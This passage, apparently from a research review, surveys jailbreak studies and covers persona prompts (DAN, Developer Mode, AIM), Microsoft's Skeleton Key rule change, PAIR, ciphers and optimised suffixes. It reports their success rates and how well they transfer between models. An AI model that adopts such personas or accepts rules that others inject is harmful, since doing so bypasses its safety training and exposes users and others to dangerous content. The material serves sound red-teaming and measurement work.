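StrongREJECT's judge checks whether an answer is specific and convincing, but a detailed recipe can be both and still be wrong. Only an expert could properly judge a recipe for a nerve agent, and even an expert wouldn't know whether the model could have given a better one without the jailbreak.

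Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then used jailbreaks to make them answer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded arithmetic problems to involve things like bombs. They measured how much accuracy the jailbreak cost:

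jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

The tax is (B − J) / B, where B is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt using methods such as role-play and emotional manipulation, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by 91% relative to its original score. The model originally got about 94% of the problems right, so after the jailbreak it would have got about 8% right. Some other methods barely reduced accuracy, including filling the prompt with examples of the model answering forbidden questions. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest relative loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. There was no clear relationship between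 how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

Llama lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems even when Nikolić and colleagues included an instruction in the related attack not to change the essential information, so garbled questions seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. They didn't test a persona by itself, so we can't say how much a DAN prompt or a villain persona would reduce accuracy. Souly and colleagues had found a similar pattern across 37 jailbreaks, where the ones that reduced refusals most tended to make GPT-4o worse at ordinary exam questions.

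These results are for models released in 2024, so it would be risky to rely on the tax as protection now. The title of the 2026 paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* suggests that newer models lose less capability when jailbroken.

### What to ask about a reported rate

A success rate should be reported with the exact model version and test date, since developers keep changing their models, and with the interface, which shows whether the test was of a bare model or a finished product. The system prompt and the persona's position matter too. Across Zhang and colleagues' original 35 personas, GPT-4o-mini's lowest refusal rate on AdvBench requests was 47.5% with the persona in the system prompt, 62.7% with it at the start of the user's message, and 84.8% with it at the end.

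Readers should also know how many attempts the attack had at each request, and whether the baseline had the same number. They should know what counted as success, whether anyone checked the judge model's verdicts against human ones on similar responses, and whether the judge model also helped write the attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the Qwen3 judge model had also written the persuasive prompts. Those prompts had the highest success rate under that judge, 52.7%, but only 6.7% under the separately trained classifier.

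Finally, a rate may leave out the prompts that failed. Suppose a program writes 100 personas, and a researcher discards 90 that never work and reports that the other ten succeed 80% of the time. The success rate for all 100 is 8%. Zhang and colleagues' published rates are for the best of about 400 new descriptions that their program produced for each model. They tested that description on fresh requests, which reduced the risk that it was chosen by luck, but the rates still don't show how often a typical persona would succeed.

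## Does an attack written for one company's model work on another's?

An attack can carry over between models in two ways. In prompt transfer, the same text works on both models, as it would if a DAN prompt written for ChatGPT also worked when pasted into Gemini. In method transfer, the attacker repeats the same procedure on the second model and ends up with different text that works there. For example, an attacker who used a program to invent and test characters for ChatGPT could run it again to find new ones for Gemini.

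Prompt transfer takes less skill than method transfer, since the attacker only has to copy a prompt. Method transfer is harder to stop because a developer can train its model to refuse a known dangerous prompt, but that may not help against a procedure that generates a new one each time.

The model on which someone developed an attack is the source model, and the model on which they then try it is the target model. Xu and colleagues compare the two with a transfer ratio:

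transfer ratio = η / α

α is the attack success rate on the source model, and η is the success rate of the same prompts on the target. If prompts succeed 40% of the time on the source and 10% on the target, the ratio η/α is 0.25. A ratio above 1 means the prompts work better on the target.

The ratio can be misleading because it ignores how often a model answers without an attack. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023, which people had aimed mainly at ChatGPT, succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 55.5% on Google's PaLM 2, a ratio of 0.81. PaLM 2 answered 52.8% of the questions with no jailbreak, so on average the prompts added less than three percentage points, even though the ratio suggests strong prompt transfer. They added about 18 points on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4.

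### Personas written by GPT-4

Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner test of prompt transfer later in 2023. They listed 43 categories of harmful content that AI companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 wrote one question for each category, five personas likely to answer it, and three prompts for each persona. The researchers sampled three responses to every prompt, or 45 per category and 1,935 per model. They then tried the same prompts on models from two other developers.

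| Model (2023) | Harmful responses without a persona | With a persona | Transfer ratio from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | – |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | 1.44 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | 0.85 |

One sentence in the paper swaps the rates for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but the abstract and the results table both give the rates as above. The paper also describes Vicuna as the least vulnerable of the three models.

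GPT-4 was only partly a source model. The researchers developed their procedure while experimenting with it, but GPT-4 wrote the final prompts without any feedback on how a target had responded. The personas were therefore not fitted to GPT-4's particular weaknesses, which makes it less surprising that they worked as well or better on other models. The researchers put the persona in the system prompt for GPT-4 and Vicuna, but in the user's message for Claude 2, which didn't support system prompts. Claude 2 had the highest rate even though a user's message carries less authority than a system prompt.

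The rates without a persona are low partly because the questions were mild. One asked how someone might spread their perspective widely, which a chatbot can answer harmlessly. GPT-4's 0.23% rate without a persona represents two responses out of 860 (20 per question), and the paper's claim that personas made harmful responses 185 times as common depends on those two.

The personas were most effective at eliciting propaganda in response to a mild question. Averaged over the three models, the success rate was 96% for promoting xenophobia, 83% for disinformation campaigns and 81% for sexism. GPT-4 also gave instructions for making methamphetamine and a bomb, but only when a person adjusted the prompts and continued the conversation. Shah and colleagues present those cases as examples and don't report a success rate or a test on the other models.

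The true rates were probably higher than the measured ones, because GPT-4 was also the judge and it missed some harmful responses. The researchers checked its judgments against 300 responses they had labelled themselves. It was right in 91% of the cases it called harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful responses. If those error rates held for GPT-4's own answers, its true rate would be about 59% instead of the measured 42%. The transfer ratios would also change if the judge missed more harmful answers from one model than from another.

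Even with these problems, the increases are too large to attribute to the judge. Shah and colleagues note that strings of nonsense characters, which other researchers had earlier optimised on Vicuna, worked 46.9% of the time on GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Personas in ordinary English worked on Claude 2 much more often. Personas from the same collection also worked on the newer open-weight models in *The Assistant Axis*.

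### Characters that the target writes for itself

*Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, which first appeared in 2023 and in a longer version in 2026, is mostly about method transfer. The attacker asks the target model to write a detailed biography of an untrustworthy character, then gives it that biography in a new chat and starts a role-play. The researchers had each target write the character's biography itself because they expected models to understand personality traits differently.

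*Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* used 40 questions from Shen and colleagues' set, ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud, with a suitable character for the model to play for each subject. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one question and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered none. In character, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38 and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered all 40. The paper also describes an automated version of the attack, in which a second copy of the target model wrote the attacker's messages. Under that version, GPT-4o-mini answered 39 questions and GPT-4.1-mini answered all 40.

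The automated figures are somewhat inflated. The researchers ran each question 20 times and counted it as answered if any run worked, although most questions did work in most runs. They also discarded 113 of the 800 conversations with GPT-4o-mini because the copy of the model that was helping the attacker refused to write the harmful request. They treat this as a fault in their program, since an attacker could try again or use a different helper. But the refusal also came from the model under test, and it stopped the attack in those conversations.

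The evidence on newer models is much more limited. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 only two questions, 20 times each, through the public websites. Gemini gave the requested information in 37 of its 40 first replies, and DeepSeek in 35. In the other five, DeepSeek displayed a harmful answer and then replaced it with a refusal, which the researchers attribute to an external filter. The paper's summary gives these results as "2 out of 2", but two questions can't show how either model would have done on all 40 questions.

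The researchers transferred a prompt between models in one case. Gemini refused to write the biography of a criminal hacker, so they gave it the one ChatGPT had written. Gemini then played the character and answered all ten malware questions. A model that refuses to invent a character may still play it, in which case an attacker benefits from access to a second company's model.

The researchers also tried giving the models only a name, with no biography. One villain's name got answers to 27 of the 40 questions from both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, counting answers that came with a disclaimer. Another, which included the title "Dr.", got 4 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28 from Gemini. Gemini answered more readily in general. An ordinary English name got 14 answers from it and 5 from GPT-3.5 Turbo. But that doesn't explain why one villain's name worked equally well on both models and the other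 did not. The models apparently associated the same name with different characters.

*Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* reports that an attempt to reproduce Shah and colleagues' attack failed because the model kept flagging the prompts as policy violations. The paper doesn't name the model. Shah and colleagues left their prompts out of their own paper, so the second team may not have tested the same text. The failure may reflect better defences on one product, and it doesn't contradict the success of the older personas on open-weight models.

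### New rules for the same Assistant

In 2024 Microsoft tested one jailbreak technique on models from six companies. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, described it in a company blog post, *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (2024). Over several turns, the user persuades the model to add a rule to its guidelines that it should answer every request, with a warning on those it would previously have refused. In one example, the user claims to have training in safety and ethics and to need uncensored answers for research.

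Skeleton Key changes the model's rules more than its character. A DAN prompt tells the model that it is somebody else, whereas with Skeleton Key the model is still the Assistant and still warns the user about dangerous content while supplying it. The most similar persona prompts are those that announce a "Developer Mode", which also depend on a claim that different rules now apply.

In Microsoft's tests in April and May 2024, the technique worked on Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. These models complied fully with requests about explosives, bioweapons, drugs, self-harm and other subjects. GPT-4 resisted unless the new rules were in the system message, even though the attack worked on an older and a newer OpenAI model and on models from five other companies.

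The post doesn't give success rates, the number of attempts, or whether the testers adapted the wording to each model. The technique clearly carried over, but the post doesn't show whether the same wording worked on different models.

### Fewer refusals on other models, but little extra harm

By 2025 researchers could measure prompt transfer for personas that a program had fitted to a particular model. Zhang and colleagues took the descriptions that their evolutionary program had bred for low refusal rates on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and put them unchanged into other models' system prompts. They tested each one alone and together with persuasive rewording. These are the results on AdvBench, with the figure before the arrow showing the result without the persona:

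| Source → target | Refusals | ASR | ASR with persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o | 99.2% → 1.5% | 3.7% → 4.8% | 54.6% → 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini → Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% → 24.6% | 0.2% → 9.6% | 59.8% → 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini → Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% → 87.5% | 4.6% → 5.6% | 49.3% → 80.5% |
| GPT-4o → DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% → 62.7% | 1.9% → 3.3% | 48.9% → 63.6% |

The effect on refusals carried over almost perfectly between OpenAI's two models. It was weaker on the other companies' models and mostly disappeared on Llama. DeepSeek's row isn't directly comparable with the others because the persona used there came from a different source model.

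The persona alone produced few harmful answers, with an ASR below 10% on all four targets. The transfer ratio again gives a strange result. The persona had an ASR of 5.0% on GPT-4o-mini, the source model, and 9.6% on Qwen, for a ratio of 1.92. It would be odd to call that excellent transfer, because the attack hardly worked on the source.

The persona's contribution to the combined attack carried over much better. It added 20 percentage points to the success rate of persuasive rewording on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 16 on GPT-4o, 21 on Qwen and 31 on Llama. The persona from GPT-4o added 17 points on GPT-4o itself and 15 on DeepSeek. The large gain on Llama is surprising because the persona on its own barely reduced that model's refusals of plain requests.

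Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect, which varied more between models, with TrustLLM's jailbreak prompts. Adding the persona raised the ASR by 17 points on Qwen, 12 on Llama and 4 on DeepSeek, and left it almost unchanged on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues did not give harm scores for the transfer tests, so it is unclear whether the extra successful attacks produced only mildly harmful responses, as they may have on the source models.

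### One fixed text on agents from 2025

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), Yildirim tested more recent commercial models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools. The 176 malicious tasks came from the AgentHarm benchmark, and GPT-4o scored how much of each task the agent completed. The personalization was a short biography of the user, not an adversarial persona. It described a project coordinator who liked reading and films, and one version added that the user had a mental health condition.

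These biographies mostly made the agents more cautious. DeepSeek V3.2's average score on the malicious tasks fell from 38.9% to 32.1% with the basic biography and 29.2% with the health disclosure. The agents also became less helpful with harmless tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 59.5% to 50.7% with the basic biography and 44.6% with the health disclosure. Knowing about an ordinary user didn't weaken these models' safety, but these results are only weak evidence about biographies designed to justify a harmful request.

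Yildirim's other test is more directly relevant to transfer because it gave every model the same jailbreak text, adapted from earlier research. The text sets rules for the model's replies and gives it only a minimal persona, that of a very direct assistant that always complies.

| Model | Harm score, plain task | Harm score with jailbreak text | Refusals, plain task | Refusals with jailbreak text |
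|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.9% | 85.3% | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.1% | 23.7% | 48.9% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.3% | 22.8% | 61.9% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 13.2% | 44.3% | 70.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.2% | 4.3% | 88.6% | 94.9% |

The text stopped DeepSeek from refusing any requests and more than doubled the harm done by both DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. It made Claude Haiku and GPT-5 mini safer, perhaps because they recognised it as a jailbreak. Changes in refusal rates didn't always match changes in harm. Gemini 3 Pro refused less often without doing more harm, while GPT-5.2 refused slightly more often but completed more of the malicious work overall. Yildirim gives no success rate for a source model, so these results can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio, but they show that the same text can have opposite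 effects on models of about the same age.

### Carrying prompts over and starting afresh

Most of the transfer research from 2026 concerns jailbreaks in general. Xu and colleagues measured both kinds of transfer for 13 attacks. They ran each method afresh on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. They also wrote prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them unchanged on three open-weight targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). These are the averages for six of the attacks:

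| Attack | ASR when run afresh | ASR of transferred prompts | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | 61.4% | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| LLM-Adaptive (optimises the prompt for a compliant opening) | 57.7% | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAIR (a model keeps rewriting the prompt) | 50.2% | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 48.6% | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| CipherChat (ciphers) | 27.4% | 3.7% | 0.14 |
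| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 25.6% | 11.4% | 2.62 |

All 13 methods worked better when Xu and colleagues ran them from scratch than when they reused the prompts. The two sets of results come from different sets of models, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much an attacker loses by reusing prompts. But it fits the expectation that rerunning a method works better than reusing its prompts.

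DrAttack has the highest transfer ratio, although its transferred prompts rarely worked, because a low success rate on the source model inflates the ratio. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the source models, DrAttack succeeded only 2.5% of the time when the researchers ran it afresh. If prompts from such a source succeed 11% of the time on a weaker target, the ratio is above 4, and a few ratios like that can raise the average a great deal. Persuasive rewording is a better example of an attack that carries over, because both its transfer ratio and its success rate on the targets were fairly high.

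Method transfer was uneven too. Xu and colleagues describe it with a concentration index:

C = Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)²

where αᵢ is the attack's success rate on model i, and the inner sum adds up the success rates on all the models. With ten models, C is 0.1 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. Dividing 1 by C gives roughly the number of models on which the attack is effective. ActorBreaker's index was 0.11, or about nine models. LLM-Adaptive's was 0.16, or about six, and in fact it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four. An attacker who had tried it only on DeepSeek-V3, where it worked 99% of the time, would have had no warning that it would fail completely on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

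None of the 13 attacks is a fixed persona. Xu and colleagues include DAN in their classification of jailbreaks but did not test it. PAIR can use role-play, but its results don't show how much of its success came from role-play. Cisco's multi-turn role-play attacks are more relevant to personas, and they also worked far better on some commercial models than on others.

### The famous personas on newer models

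The most direct recent test of whether persona prompts transfer between models comes from *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which tried three well-known prompts on six models, using 100 harmful requests. The prompts were DAN, Developer Mode and AIM, which casts the model as an amoral adviser in the style of Machiavelli. Each attack had five attempts at each request and succeeded if any of them worked. The plain requests also had five attempts each.

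| Model | Plain request | Developer Mode | DAN | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 59% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 64% | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the personas did worse than asking directly. Luo and Han think that developers have trained newer models against these particular characters, which is likely, given how long the prompts have been public. The results for GPT-3.5 fit this explanation, because it resisted AIM almost completely but not Developer Mode. Age doesn't fully explain the differences between models, however, since Llama 3 is newer than Llama 2 and was much easier to attack with all three prompts.

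Copying a prompt can still work on a well-defended model, even though the three persona prompts failed. A fixed template that disguises the harmful request succeeded on 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 attempts at each request. Plain requests with the same number of attempts succeeded only 8% and 6% of the time. Copying a persona might work too, since the three that failed were all famous. Qin and colleagues' newly written villain scenes usually succeeded with the same text on both Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-V3.2, but those are open-weight models, and Luo and Han's two most resistant models are closed.

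Ordinary personas can also affect models differently. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* gave seven older open-weight models five short personality descriptions, one for each of the Big Five traits, and tested them with three automated attacks. None of the descriptions made any model answer a plain harmful request. But on Llama 2 7B, a conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. It raised the second attack's rate by four percentage points and didn't change the third's. Some descriptions made attacks less successful. On Llama 3.1 8B, one reduced an attack's success rate from 54% to 2%.

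At least one personality increased the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but no trait was consistently safe or dangerous. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their personas strengthened persuasive rewording on every model they tried. Their program bred those personas to reduce refusals, whereas the personality descriptions had nothing to do with safety. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one other attack on the new targets, so their personas might have been less dependable with a wider range of attacks.

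### Narrow attacks and broad ones

Two other studies from the autumn of 2026 used no adversarial personas but measured, on a larger scale, how often prompts that work on one model also work on others. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that authorise payments, and replayed every attack against all 14 models. At levels 2 to 4 of the test, none of the 2,809 attacks caused an unauthorised payment on more than five models. Ten single-message attacks worked, each on only one model. Of the 73 multi-turn attacks that worked, 33 worked on one model and 28 on two.

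At level 5, where the agent's own instructions were to comply, 13 multi-turn attacks succeeded on 13 of the 14 models. *APort Vault* attributes this to the instruction rather than the quality of the attacks. It concludes that a company could probably avoid a known attack by switching to another model, but would gain no general protection. The same may be true of a persona prompt fitted to one product.

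In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found broader transfer. They used a program to adjust jailbreak prompts on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model whose internals guided the changes, and then sent the finished prompts to other models. The prompts covered nine types of attack, including persuasion and fictional scenarios. Averaged over two versions of the method, the prompts succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

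On six small open-weight models, the tuned prompts succeeded between 41.2% of the time (Llama 3.1 8B) and 60.6% of the time (Qwen3.5 9B). Before tuning, they had succeeded between 15.7% and 35.4% of the time on the same models. Tuning the prompts to one model therefore made them considerably more effective on others, including models from different companies. The version of the method that was usually weaker on the model used for tuning was stronger on every model the prompts were transferred to.

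It is hard to say how much less effective the prompts were on Claude than on Qwen2.5-14B, because Wu and colleagues report several success rates for Qwen. The rates differ partly because the program's adjustments worked less well once it had turned them into ordinary text. The transfer ratio ranges from about 0.35 to 0.58, depending on which rate one uses. Either way, an attacker with no access to Claude while preparing the prompts could expect about one in five to work on the version that Wu and colleagues tested.

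### The newest commercial models

None of the studies described here tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading commercial models in December 2026. Their developers or outside testers may have tried persona attacks on them. The results above may not hold for these models, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted in opposite ways to the same text, and Llama 3 was more vulnerable to famous personas than the model it replaced.

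Franco's tests are the closest in date, but they covered only Anthropic's models, so they can't show whether attacks transfer between companies. The persuasive attacks that still sometimes worked on Claude Fable 5.1 were newly written for each request, so they are evidence that the method transfers between versions, but they don't show whether a specific prompt does.

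## What makes an attack carry over, and when does it fail?

In Yildirim's test, the same jailbreak text made some models more harmful and others safer. This may be because some models represent language more similarly than others, and so share more weaknesses. Angell and colleagues tested this idea on open-weight models, whose activations researchers can examine.

The study tested 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 types of attack to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT produced 10,329 prompts. Each model responded to every prompt ten times, giving more than two million responses in total. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, counting transfer from one model to another separately from transfer in the opposite direction. The study included no closed commercial models, and its newest models date from late 2024.

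### How alike are two models?

Comparing two models' activations number by number doesn't work, because the lists may differ in length and the same position can mean different things. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model represents as close together. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each one, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. Joining every instruction to its neighbours produces a graph, or network of links, and two models are similar if their graphs contain many of the same links:

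similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

G and G′ are the two models' sets of links. The numerator is the number of links in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one.

For example, if we keep only two neighbours for each instruction, a request for a bread recipe might have requests about pizza dough and cake as its neighbours in one model, and requests about pizza dough and soup in the other. The models share one of the three distinct links, so the similarity for this instruction is 1/3. The full measure pools the links for all 10,000 instructions. With 100 neighbours per instruction, a similarity of 0.5 means the models agree on about 67 of them on average, while two models that agreed only by chance would have a similarity of about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5.

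The measure uses harmless instructions so that it doesn't simply detect similar refusal training. But it also uses the layer that best predicted transfer, so it may look somewhat better than it would on new models.

### What similarity and strength predict

The other predictor is a jailbreak's strength on the source model, meaning its average score over the ten responses. For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well strength on the source distinguished prompts that succeeded on the target from prompts that failed. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

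No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, so high similarity was a fairly reliable sign that the strongest attacks on one model would be the ones to work on the other. Less similar pairs varied widely, and in some of them an attack's strength on the source model was still a good predictor of whether it would work on the target. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and accepted that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

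The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large. They form 15 distinct pairs, four of which combine models from the same family. The researchers averaged the results for the two directions of each pair, so the full set of 380 ordered pairs provides only 190 separate results.

The AUROC can be high even when few attacks carry over. If only 1% of the prompts work on a well-defended target, and those are the strongest 1% on the source, the AUROC is 1 even though 99% fail. An attacker would learn which prompts to try first, but not how many to expect to work.

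Someone at Angell's talk argued that a Llama model before refusal training and the same model afterwards should represent harmless prompts almost identically, yet would refuse very different things. Angell agreed that one could construct such exceptions and said this was why the team had used so much data. But companies put a lot of work into refusal training, so two commercial models could be very similar by this measure and still differ in what they refuse, which is what matters to an attacker.

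### Making one model resemble another

To test whether similarity between models causes attacks to transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers to harmless instructions, a process called distillation. They also trained the student on its own refusals, because further training can otherwise weaken a model's safety training. The student was never trained on the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

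Similarity rose in all three pairs. In the largest pair, with Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then succeeded on the teacher more often than before, both for the existing prompts and for new suffixes (strings of characters added to the end of a request) that the researchers optimised on the student. Angell described the gains on the existing prompts as perhaps "a little bit marginal", though they were larger for the larger models.

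Distillation made the student's weaknesses a better guide to the teacher's by changing which prompts were strong on the student. The teacher stayed the same, so each existing prompt worked on it exactly as well as before. For example, AIM, the Machiavelli persona, originally had an average score of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B largely resisted it. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it resisted AIM too. AIM then no longer counts as a strong attack on Qwen, so the transfer rate can rise without any attack becoming more effective on Llama.

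This is better evidence of cause than the correlation, but besides changing how similar the two models are, distillation gives them some of the same training text and probably makes their answers alike in style. Another person at the talk wondered whether extra training alone could have made Qwen more robust, whoever the teacher was. Angell didn't think the team had enough evidence to tell whether that was the reason or whether Qwen had acquired something from Llama.

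### Personas and ciphers

The final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer "far more often" than ciphers. The proposed reason is that ordinary language draws on meanings that models represent in similar ways, while a cipher depends on the quirks of one model. The comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't establish how large the advantage is, but it agrees with Xu and colleagues' results, in which persuasive rewording carried over much better than ciphers.

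"Persona-style" has a broad meaning here and includes many attacks that don't give the model a character. Angell's examples in the talk were programs that reword a request to appeal to authority or claim an educational purpose, and prompts that set up a hypothetical situation. AIM does give the model a character, and it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. A fixed character may therefore transfer poorly even if the wider category transfers well.

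The gap could also arise because persona attacks succeed more often than ciphers in general, even if models represent the two kinds of prompt in the same way. Suppose that persona attacks succeed on half of all requests, ciphers succeed on 5%, and success on one model is unrelated to success on another. Half of the persona attacks that worked on the source model would then work on the target, compared with 5% of the ciphers. Angell said that persona attacks were the most successful as well as the most transferable, so their higher success rate may explain some of the gap.

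Ciphers can also fail because the model can't read them. In one of Angell's examples, a request to control someone else's computer was written without vowels, and the model gave ordinary advice about logging in remotely. Larger models should decode such text better, and skilled testers still use ciphers, as in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. So the gap between personas and ciphers might be smaller on today's leading commercial models than on the ones Angell and colleagues tested.

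### Attacks in text and attacks inside the model

Jailbreaks hidden in images have been much harder to transfer than jailbreaks in text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested more than 40 models that accept both images and text. Researchers could adjust an image until it jailbroke the model they were attacking, but the image had little or no effect on any other model.

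*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this by separating attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. For example, two small networks might compute the same two internal numbers for every input. Network A outputs the first one it stores. Network B stores them in the opposite order and outputs the second. The networks give identical answers, so any change to the input affects both in the same way. But adding 5 to the first stored number in each network raises A's output by 5 and leaves B's unchanged.

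Their proof covers a more general case. Write the first network as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of internal numbers for input x, and w gives the weight of each number in the output. A second network can use the internal numbers Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a matrix that rearranges or mixes the numbers. The two Qs cancel, so the outputs are the same for every x. Adding δ to the internal numbers, however, changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. These are equal only if the two internal arrangements happen to line up in the right way.

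If Q is a random rotation, the strongest internal attack on the first network is as likely to push the second network's output away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The average size of this effect, in either direction, is about √(2/(πH)) times the attack's effect on the first network, where H is the length of the list. For Llama 3.1 8B, where H is 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues found much the same in real models. They attacked language models with "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any words and are fed directly into the model. These could jailbreak the model they were optimised for but mostly had no effect on other models, even ones that used lists of the same length. The researchers then optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. A single suffix's success rate could range from 0% to 100%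 depending on the model. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, and the part that processed images made little difference. According to a later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, attacks on internal representations also transfer after researchers align the models' internal geometry.

A persona prompt is ordinary text, so an attacker can send the same prompt to any chatbot. That makes transfer possible but doesn't make it likely. The proof guarantees transfer only between models that give the same output for every input, and chatbots from different companies don't. Being text also doesn't explain why personas would transfer better than ciphers, since ciphers are text too.

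### Meaningless suffixes

Optimised suffixes are text too, although they usually look like nonsense. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 of them on each of four small or older open-weight models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other requests and measured how far it moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction:

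push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

Here v is the refusal direction, a is the model's activations at the end of the request alone, and a′ is its activations when the suffix is present. If the activations score 8 along v without the suffix and 3 with it, the push is 5.

In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests. The similarity in meaning between two requests mattered much less and explained at most 5% of the variation in success. A suffix can apparently work on an unrelated request because it suppresses refusal in general.

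Most of this concerns transfer between requests on one model. When the researchers tested transfer between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B, suffixes from Llama worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Perhaps a suffix that can overcome Llama's stronger refusals is more than strong enough to overcome Qwen's weaker ones. But Qwen was also easier to attack with its own suffixes, so the asymmetry may depend more on the target model than on the quality of the suffixes. Angell's similarity measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry by itself.

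It is uncertain how much of this applies to personas. Angell thinks that suffixes work mainly by suppressing the refusal direction, and that personas work in a more complicated way, by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. But Ball and colleagues found signs in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism within one model.

### Are the same personas dangerous everywhere?

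Rank transfer means that the most dangerous personas on one model are also the most dangerous on another, so testing personas on the first model can help identify which to worry about on the second. Success rates can still differ widely. If three personas succeed 60%, 40% and 20% of the time on one model and 3%, 2% and 1% on another, the ranking carries over perfectly, although the transfer ratio is only 0.05.

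Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, measured this with 25 personas built from the Big Five personality traits. Ten had one trait set high or low, and ten combined several. Four represented the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, separately and together, and one was a neutral baseline. The researchers put a description of each persona, about 50 words long, in the system prompt and gave each model about 380 harmful requests. An automatic classifier judged the answers.

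They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

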